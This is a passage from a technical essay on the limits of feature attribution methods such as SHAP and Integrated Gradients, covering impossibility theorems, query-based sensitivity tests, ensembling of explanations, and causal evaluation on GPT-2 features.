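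The worst case might rarely occur in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether attributions could predict which direction of change was better and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to random on the three image datasets, where the researchers tested single pixels.

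These results rule out less than the paper's title may suggest. The theorem concerns attributions at one input, whereas *InstaSHAP* treats a feature's scores at all inputs as a function. With one feature, that function determines the model up to a constant. For $x^2 - x$, the scores at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are −0.09, 0 and 0.11, so the user can see that the output is rising. With several features, interactions limit this approach, because SHAP divides a group's joint effect equally among its members, as in the earlier examples of the maximum and the product.

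The conclusion that a model depends on R somewhere is also weaker than a prediction about small changes at one input. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's exact SHAP value is nonzero anywhere on the extended support, the function uses that feature somewhere on that support. Their theorem applies to the version of SHAP that draws absent features independently of the others. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the conditional version can give a large score to an irrelevant feature.

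Further assumptions about the model can make explanations more useful. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Gradients become informative if the function is known to have small gradients and little curvature. Guaranteeing that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood, not just at one point, can also make it more useful.

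*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an impossibility result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more general reply. It accepts many criticisms of these methods as guidance for research but objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on them until their targets have perfect definitions. That objection is fair for exploratory work but less persuasive when someone uses a score near zero to decide who may join a clinical trial, one of the uses Bilodeau and colleagues criticise.

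Their own remedy is to query the model directly. To test whether a feature matters near an input, a user changes it at random $n$ times and checks whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and $\delta$ is the largest change tried, this test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

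With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92% for one feature. For ten features that change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% takes about 20,000 queries. Querying the model this way is close to ablation, but with many small changes instead of one large one, so the theorems are a reason to put more weight on the ablation than on the averaged heatmap.

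### When attribution methods disagree

If SHAP ranks R first and Integrated Gradients ranks it tenth, the researcher must choose between them before the argument can start. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to choices in the methods' design, including the reference, the path from the reference to the input, and how the method alters inputs. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions, which would at least show whether two methods were measuring the same thing.

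Averaging heatmaps from different attribution methods can give a worse result than using the best single method. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, combined ten methods and masked the 20 highest-ranked image patches. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, the best single method had a fidelity score of 0.34, where lower is better, and a simple average of all ten had 0.37. On images of skin lesions, the scores were 0.52 and 0.57.

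Xu and colleagues did better by combining only explanations whose differences from the consensus fitted a statistical model of noise. With this filter, four voting rules scored between 0.30 and 0.32 on ImageNet. But no combination beat the best single method on ImageNet on a related measure of whether masking changed the predictions. Two of the ten methods, occlusion and feature ablation, also work by removing parts of the image, so a masking test may favour them.

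Disagreement can also come from differences between models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that stays the same across them must be wrong about some of them. This doesn't rule out finding which features one fixed model uses, but the answer may not apply after retraining.

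Agreement between methods isn't strong evidence either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from GPT-2 small as it read one-sentence film reviews. They trained small classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from these features and computed attributions for the classifiers. They then increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

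For a small neural classifier and 116 features, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effects measured by intervening on GPT-2, and none predicted their direction. Part of the gap may arise because the attributions explain the classifier, and GPT-2 may use the features differently.

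Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared averaged SHAP scores with scores for single sentences, this time by ablating features in 100 sentences. When all features were included, the single-sentence scores predicted the size of an effect much better, because many features with high averages were inactive in a given sentence and removing an inactive feature does nothing. Among active features only, the averages predicted size about as well for the linear classifier and better for the neural one. The single-sentence scores still predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with −0.31 for the averages in the linear case.

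Averaging probably causes much of the loss of direction. In a linear classifier, a feature's signed scores nearly cancel across the data, and the sign of what remains can depend on chance differences between the evaluation sentences and the reference sentences. The classifier's weights don't have this problem, and they had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects when the researchers increased the features. A high mean absolute score can therefore identify a feature worth ablating, but finding out which way the feature pushes the output requires the weights, single-sample scores or the ablation itself.
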